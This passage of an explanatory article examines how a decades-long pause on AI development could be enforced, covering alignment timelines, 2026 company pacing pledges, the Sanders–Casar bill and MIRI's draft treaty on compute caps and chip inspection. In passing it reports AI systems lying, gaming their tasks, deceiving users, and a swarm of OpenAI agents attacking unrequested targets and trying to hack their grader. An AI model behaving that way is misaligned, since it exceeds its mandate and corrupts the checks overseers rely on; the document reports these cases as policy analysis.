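# Keeping a pause on AI development in force for decades: enforcement, institutions and erosion

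## What a pause of decades means and what could end it

An extended pause on AI is a halt on the development of more capable general-purpose AI that is meant to last for decades if necessary. No such pause existed in December 2026. The idea comes from people who fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all intellectual work, before anyone knows how to do so safely. They generally expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come first, meaning AI that matches humans across all kinds of intellectual work, including AI research. Nobody yet has a dependable method of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A short delay would be enough if such a method were two years away, but an extended pause is meant for the case where it is twenty or thirty years away.

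People have used the word "pause" to mean very different things. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander described a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was or whether it was possible. They came closest to agreeing on a ban on the largest models, such as those trained with more computation than GPT-4, with smaller ones still legal.

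Pacing is a milder measure than a pause because it slows development without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, describes options of both kinds. One would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. That amounts to a pause because it leaves nothing for training new models, and the group treats it as a stopgap. Another would reserve, say, 70% for customers and 25% for safety work that companies must publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else, so development would continue with little computing power. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen of the same group, who wants to spread development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

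A permanent ban would give up superintelligence for good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this would be a serious mistake. He also thinks it is not really an option, because some development will eventually get past any restraint (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). An extended pause, unlike a permanent ban, has exit conditions, which set out when governments would relax or lift it. The most detailed plan for an extended pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would keep the halt until, among other things, alignment researchers had a record of success spanning several years.

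The plan is international because a national pause would be short. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, they might gain a couple of years.

### What a pause has to hold back

AI progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute cap is a legal limit on the training compute of any one model.

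Chips make a cap enforceable. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and they are specialised and expensive. As Carlsmith notes, the most advanced ones depend on a few firms, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Their data centres also use a lot of electricity. All this makes it possible for inspectors to find and count the chips. The common unit for quantities of hardware is the H100-equivalent, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

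Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, so it can partly substitute for more chips. It is also easier to hide and move than chips are, because a better training method may fit into a few pages of code that a researcher can memorise. Carlsmith thinks the US might satisfy itself that China was building no new data centres, but would find it much harder to rule out a secret research team using whatever chips had escaped control. Enforcement is a little easier because research on algorithms currently needs a lot of compute for experiments, and because Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to it.

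Data, the material a model learns from, is hard to regulate because anyone can copy it and, for some subjects, AI systems can produce more of it. Better data also makes a model more capable at a given level of compute, so it weakens a cap on compute, as better algorithms do.

A cap on training does not restrict models that already exist. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters its developer has published, and no government can recall the copies. This is one reason MIRI wants the halt to begin before a dangerous system exists. Once one exists, governments would have to police the use of AI as well as its training.

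### How long alignment might take

MIRI argues for a pause of decades partly because of the limits in how well developers understand and control their models. A model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers set during training, rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers had not solved by late 2025. Users could still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models lied or gamed their tasks. MIRI proposes decades more as a precaution than as a forecast. It argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that a five-year pause might cut the risk a lot and still not be enough.

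How long a pause would need to last depends largely on who does the alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, said that if only humans worked on alignment, a decade "probably wouldn't be enough". With a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed, he found it plausible that a few years would be enough. MIRI doubts that anyone will have such helpers in time, because early AGIs might be too weak to solve the problem or might themselves be misaligned.

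Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use the time to raise human intelligence first, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on their book's website, argues that the main obstacle is the lack of any chance to retry after a failure. It says humanity would probably solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer after three hundred years of theory it could not test on a real superintelligence, as astronomers once settled on a Sun that circles the Earth. If that is right, time alone would help less than one might hope, and even thirty years may be too few.

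The optimists also have evidence. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives two reasons for the growing optimism. Models gain a working understanding of human values from the human text they train on, and capabilities have advanced gradually enough for researchers to learn from failures and try again. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Leike told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

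The disagreement is largely about whether good behaviour in today's systems will carry over to much stronger ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already disagreeing about this in 2018 or 2019. Irving expects a sharp change somewhere above human level, where nobody has data. He recalled a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When its developers then taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. That model was old and weak, and Irving grants that generalisation may improve as models do, but he would not rely on it so heavily.

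Even some people inside the leading companies think alignment is not improving fast enough. Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), judged that more capable models were also better aligned, but that the improvement was not keeping up with the stakes. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Neither view implies that solving these problems would take decades. Forecasts don't help much either. On Metaculus, 218 forecasters gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, but that question covers only one company and a short period.

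Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he said, it would stop. He did want to slow down, because AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied a day later that this was not nearly enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that a very small risk requires "many years of slowdown", far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate from there. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would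 resume development as slowly as the US could without losing.

The plan from Lifland's group reaches superintelligence around 2040 and does not call for a thirty-year halt. But according to 80,000 Hours, it also lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Governments could therefore begin by pacing development and end up in an extended pause that none of them intended.

Whether a pause is undesirable depends partly on how soon developers can make AI safe, but whether it is feasible is a separate question. If MIRI is right and nobody learns to align superintelligence for a generation, governments would have to keep a pause in force for that long, and it could fail in at least five ways.

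### Five ways a pause can fail

*The technology outgrows the rules.* A compute cap stays fixed while methods improve (threefold a year, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use) and chips get cheaper. Each year, a training run under the cap yields a more capable model, and the smallest cluster of chips worth inspecting shrinks. If this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. A new approach that needed few chips could make the cap ineffective much sooner. All of this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. It is the clearest case of erosion, the gradual loss of a pause's effect while it formally remains in force.

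*A party cheats.* A covert project is forbidden development done in secret, with or without a state behind it. How much it tempts a government depends on what the government believes about its rivals. Carlsmith's toy model has two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%; if the rival does, 60%; if neither rushes, 10%. If you expect the rival to race, racing looks better, because a 50% risk is lower than a 60% risk and you would also rather lead the world that survives. If you expect the rival to hold back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and you may well decide that no advantage is worth that. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, which game theorists call a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

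The numbers are only illustrative, and a government that dismisses the risk of extinction will not reason this way. But the model shows that suspicion can end a pause even if nobody cheats. This is why every serious proposal emphasizes verification, which gives one party good reason to be confident that another is keeping the rules.

*A party leaves.* A new government may withdraw from the agreement. The danger depends on breakout time, which is how long a party that openly abandons the rules needs to build what they forbid. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout time is uncomfortably short under their plan, because it keeps existing chips in use under inspection. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a party that left might need a decade or more to rebuild. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the problem grows with time if data centres keep multiplying, because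 after a late breakdown the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. States that never joined pose much the same threat from the start.

*Political support fades.* Thirty years is more than seven US presidential terms. Most of the leaders who signed would be gone, and their successors would inherit the costs. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) compares the temptation to develop advanced AI with the temptation to run a tax haven. Tax havens persist although most governments want them gone, and Barnett argued that the gains from advanced AI would be far greater. Irving was less worried about the economic cost. He told Reed that people would keep finding better uses for existing models even if all training stopped for ten years, though he made no such claim about thirty. Support can also fade without a formal exit, as inspectors lose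 their budgets and violations go unpunished while the treaty stands. If a pause works, the disaster it was meant to prevent never happens, which makes the danger easier to doubt.

*The pause continues after its reason has gone.* Barnett points out that Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. He sees several reasons a pause on AI might also last longer than intended. Workers who fear for their jobs might defend it, and governments might fear the sudden leap in capability that would follow if they lifted it. Above all, if the rules require proof that a new system is safe, nobody may be able to supply it for decades or even centuries, since a deceptive AI could hide its intentions. Carlsmith, who is much more supportive of restraint, also warns against requiring formal proof, because the world faces other risks while it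 waits. MIRI assumes that leaders could shorten a long halt if they came to think a brief one was enough, but Barnett's examples suggest that this may not be easy.

A sunset clause, under which rules lapse on a set date unless the parties renew them, makes it harder for a pause to outlast its purpose. But it also lets governments that have tired of the pause end it while it is still needed, simply by not renewing it.

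### Five questions for every case

No halt on AI has a track record, but bans on weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and commercial whaling do. The same questions apply to them and to the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026:

- Who decides? Two governments can act faster than a hundred, but one election may be enough to change the mind of either.
- What do they measure? An outsider can check a number of chips far more easily than the purpose of a research project.
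- How do they find cheating? It matters whether inspectors can go where they like, and how long a covert project could run before anyone noticed.
- What do they do when they find it? The answer may be anything from a protest to an attack on a data centre, and it has to come within the breakout time.
- How do they change or end the rules? A cap may have to tighten every year without a new treaty each time, and someone must have the authority to declare that the exit conditions hold.

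## Company pledges and national bills in 2026

The closest things to a halt in December 2026 were company pledges to slow down and an American bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator was ready. Nobody designed either to last thirty years, but they are what companies and legislators offered, so it matters how long they could bind anyone.

### The pacing pledges

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development. On 12 September its chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents went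 after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well, though that is far shorter than a pause of twenty or thirty years.

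Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei warned that parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

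Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, though this did not oblige any of them to slow down. The Trump administration opposed the idea, as did David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI. But by November, according to Amodei, the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

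On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing more generally. The government could block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas.

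Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself "as an experiment", lasting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*.

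The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote scathingly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from truly dangerous AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

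### How much time a waiting period buys

During a waiting period, engineers continue their research with the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given. In a hypothetical case where the new model would double the pace of research, a 60-day wait sets the company back 30 days, because the same work would have taken 30 days with the new model. If the new model would raise the pace by only a tenth, the wait sets the company back five or six days. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI already does much of the research, and the delays add up over successive generations of models.

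Two groups have estimated the total. Gould and Bostock looked at the arrival of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project looked at two earlier milestones, full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports the project's results as medians of wide distributions.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
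|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

Gould and Bostock's figures look much more favourable than two months, but most of the gap may come from the choice of milestone. Superintelligence arrives later, after more generations of models and therefore more waits. For the white-collar work milestone, which also comes later, the AI Futures Project's range of three and a half to five months includes 126 days.

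The AI Futures Project generously assumed in its model that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, and that the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid acceleration. Anthropic's actual pledge covers only its own models, and only those that advance the frontier. Lifland still calls 14 days "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique. The six-week delay to pretraining does less, because research continues in the meantime. In the model, it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

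Even 126 days is only about 1% of thirty years. An agency could keep lengthening the wait, but human researchers would still be free to improve AI with the help of older models. Enforcing the wait also requires someone to judge what counts as improving a future model. Amodei describes a spectrum from AI that writes code for filtering data, which he considers unremarkable, to AI that builds its successor without human involvement. A company in a hurry would have a strong incentive to describe its work as harmless.

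### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

The definition of superintelligence narrowed between those two dates. Sanders and Casar's first summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition would have banned AGI too. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the later version covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction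 or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it beats humans in most domains or tasks.

Neither definition sets a number that inspectors could check. They would have to test what a system can do, which is possible only after the developer has built it. The pause uses a more practical threshold, applying to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". Developers can calculate the number of operations before they start training, but any fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve.

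Under the bill, the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities, supervise their removal, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

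These exit conditions concern the regulator, so a president could end the pause sooner by filling the posts quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The pause might last a year or ten, whether or not anyone had learned to build AI safely. The permanent ban would remain after the pause ended. It has no exit conditions, so Congress would have to repeal or amend it even if researchers solved alignment.

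Critics have objected to the bill's scope and permanence. Casar told reporters that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as an ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is serious if the traits alone make a system illegal, since today's models do sometimes deceive their users. But Stan describes one of the traits, the ability to modify its own functions, as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which would be a much milder rule.

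The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would accept much of the plan. In Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he wrote that the US certainly needs an AI agency and may need a pause of several years, until there are better ideas about regulation and alignment. He opposed a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. His position is closer than the bill to an extended pause, because he would make the end of the halt depend on progress in regulation and alignment.

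Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. But Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and it had not become law by early December. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

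### What governments and voters wanted

The White House showed no interest in a ban. At the UN General Assembly, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the US would keep its lead over China. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were urging the UN to act that same week.

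China's president, Xi Jinping, was also in Washington that week for a state visit. Sanders urged Trump to agree with Xi on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. The visit produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and some encouragement of further cooperation. The hotline could help both governments avoid misreading an accident, but it does not limit which AI systems either may build.

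China's government has long said that it wants international rules for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that a few countries and companies might monopolise the technology. A government with that worry may see a halt as a way to preserve an American lead. All G20 members, including China, endorsed a set of AI principles on 1 and 2 September 2026. Under these principles, Forkast reported, governments should apply existing rules for each sector and not create new regulators for AI. Sanders and Casar announced their new department the next day.

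American voters were more cautious than their president. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. That would help a politician who wanted to slow AI down. It is much weaker evidence of support for a halt lasting decades, because people would have to keep supporting it after they began to notice what they were giving up.

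### What happens when the signatories leave

A company can drop a pledge whenever it likes. Embedded evaluators make a breach harder to hide, and their reports might embarrass the company, but the evaluators cannot order it to stop. Anthropic's shareholders did not seem to mind a short delay. Its stock rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait, according to Parekh. They would probably object to a halt that ended the growth they had paid for. If rivals carried on, a company that kept its pledge would also fall behind and gradually lose influence over how others built AI.

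A statute is harder to undo than a company pledge, because Congress must vote to repeal it, and harder to break, because violators risk prison. But no Congress can stop a later one from repealing its laws, and Americans elect a new House fifteen times in thirty years. Rules made by a president alone are even easier to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later.

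A president can also decline to enforce an existing law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Trump told the Justice Department in January 2025 not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the delay several times. A future president could do the same with a superintelligence ban, or appoint a secretary who grants charters freely.

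An American law would also have little power over laboratories in other countries. The sponsors would use export controls to slow them and would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but other countries could refuse to agree. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its limits based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on pledges but does not address the concern about China.

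Lifland answers that stopping first would show China that the US was serious and so make a deal more likely. Amodei, as Mowshowitz summarises him, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Both arguments support a short pause better than a long one. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the US would soon learn whether China had followed its example. If China had not, Congress would have to decide whether to keep a ban that restrained only Americans.

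## The MIRI draft treaty for a halt of unlimited length

A ban that restrained only Americans would be hard to keep for long, so a halt of decades has to include China. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty built around the United States and China. They explain the reasons for each of its fifteen articles and list older treaties with similar rules. They offer the draft as an example, call its numbers best guesses, and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would have to write. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from 2026, keeps the same numbers.

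Under Article I, each country agrees not to develop superintelligence, to stop anyone on its territory from doing so, and at least not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI training without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector therefore has to prove only that a developer exceeded a limit, not what the developer meant to build.

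### Who decides

An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, which can admit others. The Council sets policy and the budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places where someone suspects a violation. It acts only when all its members agree. Other countries can sign the treaty, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote.

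A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks how owners use them and collects intelligence from governments. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss them. The body may propose new limits as technology changes, but either Council member can veto them. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters and research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

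Scher and colleagues point out that a treaty is hard to weaken if every Council member must agree to the change. The same requirement makes it equally hard to strengthen, and a compute cap has to tighten as training methods improve. If the US and China fell out in the tenth year, either could block a lower threshold without breaking the rules. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, so one of them could also leave the inspectors short of money.

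*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sets up a more conventional agency. All parties meet at least once a year and have one vote each. A fifteen-member council supervises the inspectors. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten. A simple majority settles almost everything, so no single government can block an inspection or a lower threshold. But other countries could outvote the US and China on what happens in their own data centres, so it is hard to imagine either signing. MIRI's two-member Council is somewhat less reliable, but the two governments are more likely to join it.

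### The limits on training

The treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the cap low to leave a margin for better methods.

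A separate limit bars anyone from giving existing models more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Governments cannot recall open-weight models, but they can try to stop people from improving them on a large scale.

Smaller runs, from 10^22 FLOP up to the cap, need permission. The developer submits all the code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the US and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, so a company in India or France would need signatures from two foreign governments. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model looks dangerous. It can also test finished models to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and lower the thresholds if necessary. The book's version is more lenient, letting the developer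 go ahead if the agency has not replied within thirty days.

Anyone may train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. The technical body can exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and similar uses, even above the cap, unless a Council member objects. Separate articles restrict research into more efficient training and better chips, because otherwise AI could keep improving under the cap.

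### Finding the chips

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can visit. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 because so few chips would need about two years to reach the cap. Their calculation assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, which is realistic but favourable to the cheat. The same calculation gives these times for other clusters:

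| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When governments should have registered all clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

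The deadlines in the last column roughly match how quickly clusters of each size could finish a forbidden run. Governments would register a cluster of 100 chips by day 100, shortly before it could finish such a run, and a single H100 could not finish one within a thirty-year pause. But the draft contradicts itself on timing, because Article V gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips, while the plan in Appendix D allows two years for the smallest ones. Two years looks more realistic, since the authors expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

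Large sites are much easier to find. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and heat. A government might try to hide such a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which needs similar power lines, so inspectors would visit smelters too. Many of the other clusters would be found through manufacturers' sales records. To find the smallest, police would rely on informers, sting operations and offers to buy the chips.

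Smuggled chips are a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If someone gathered even 100,000 of them in one place, they could finish a forbidden training run in an afternoon. A site that size would be conspicuous. Ten sites of 10,000 chips would be less conspicuous, and each could finish a run in little more than a day. Because the estimate is so wide, American inspectors could account for several hundred thousand smuggled chips and still not know whether they had found them all.

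New chips are easier to count because few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most of the leading factories are in Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty that China helps to run, because China claims Taiwan as its own. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but considers itself bound by it and admits inspectors under an agreement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

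### Checking what the chips do

At a declared site, inspectors would check continuously that nobody was training a forbidden model. They could watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or repeat some of the computations the operator had declared. They could also slow the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so slower connections would hinder training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

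Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace much of the human inspection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips that could resist government tampering were two to five years away, and they think owners could fit existing chips with such devices within another year or two. A pause of decades would therefore probably depend on human inspectors only at first. Military and intelligence data centres would get gentler inspections from the start, which makes the treaty easier to sign but also makes those sites an obvious place to hide a covert project.

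Checking what existing AI systems are working on is much harder, because inspectors would have to look at the content of the work as well as its scale. In August 2025 MIRI thought this mattered little, since the models of the time did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. A year later Amodei said AI had drastically accelerated that research. If he is right, a treaty signed now would need to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, and the 2025 draft has only the beginnings of a system for controlling use.

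### Countries that stay outside

Members need the technical body's permission to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members, and it would normally refuse. They also need permission to export any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones. Members can transfer AI chips to each other fairly freely under supervision, but transferring chip-making machines needs the agreement of the whole Council, because a country could join, build up an industry and then leave.

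These controls should become more effective with time. AI chips last only a few years in use, so non-members would gradually lose the ones they had. In a separate post about non-members, MIRI argues that if the US, China and their close allies all joined, no other country could make state-of-the-art chips. MIRI also proposes rewards for joining, including access to members' computers for approved uses and help for poorer countries with the cost of monitoring. Countries that refused to join would face import bans on their AI services and, if they had many chips, sanctions.

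Outsiders could still improve algorithms and so make do with fewer chips. MIRI replies that a country short of computing power would need many years to improve them enough. That is a reasonable answer for a five-year pause, but a thirty-year pause could give such a country enough time.

### From a complaint to an attack

Article XI sets out what happens when one country suspects another of cheating. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the complainant is not satisfied, it can ask the Council for help or for a challenge inspection. The Council can then impose more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

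When the Council orders a challenge inspection, the host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Officials may meanwhile watch the site and search anyone who leaves. No country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year. The Council orders one only if all its members agree, so China or the US could veto an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

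The draft compensates by relying on espionage and whistleblowers. The US and China each run their own verification programme, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. Neither may interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. Members must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and no employment contract can oblige anyone to keep a violation secret. The US could learn of a suspicious building in China under these rules, but an inspector would probably still have to go inside to find out what was in it.

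Article XII deals with violations that continue despite complaints. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", whether or not the offender has signed the treaty. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade or financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must publicly explain the action and the conditions for ending it, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

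Under the draft treaty, a government needs the Council's permission to inspect a data centre but not to bomb one. This could work against a small country, because the US and China would usually agree and the threat of force might be enough. Scher and colleagues point to Iran, where a cyberattack destroyed centrifuges in 2010 and Israeli and American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. Against each other, the US and China, both nuclear powers, would have few options between a protest and an act of war, and by then a promise not to retaliate would offer very little assurance. Sanctions may not be enough either. They did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

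### Why the treaty keeps the chips

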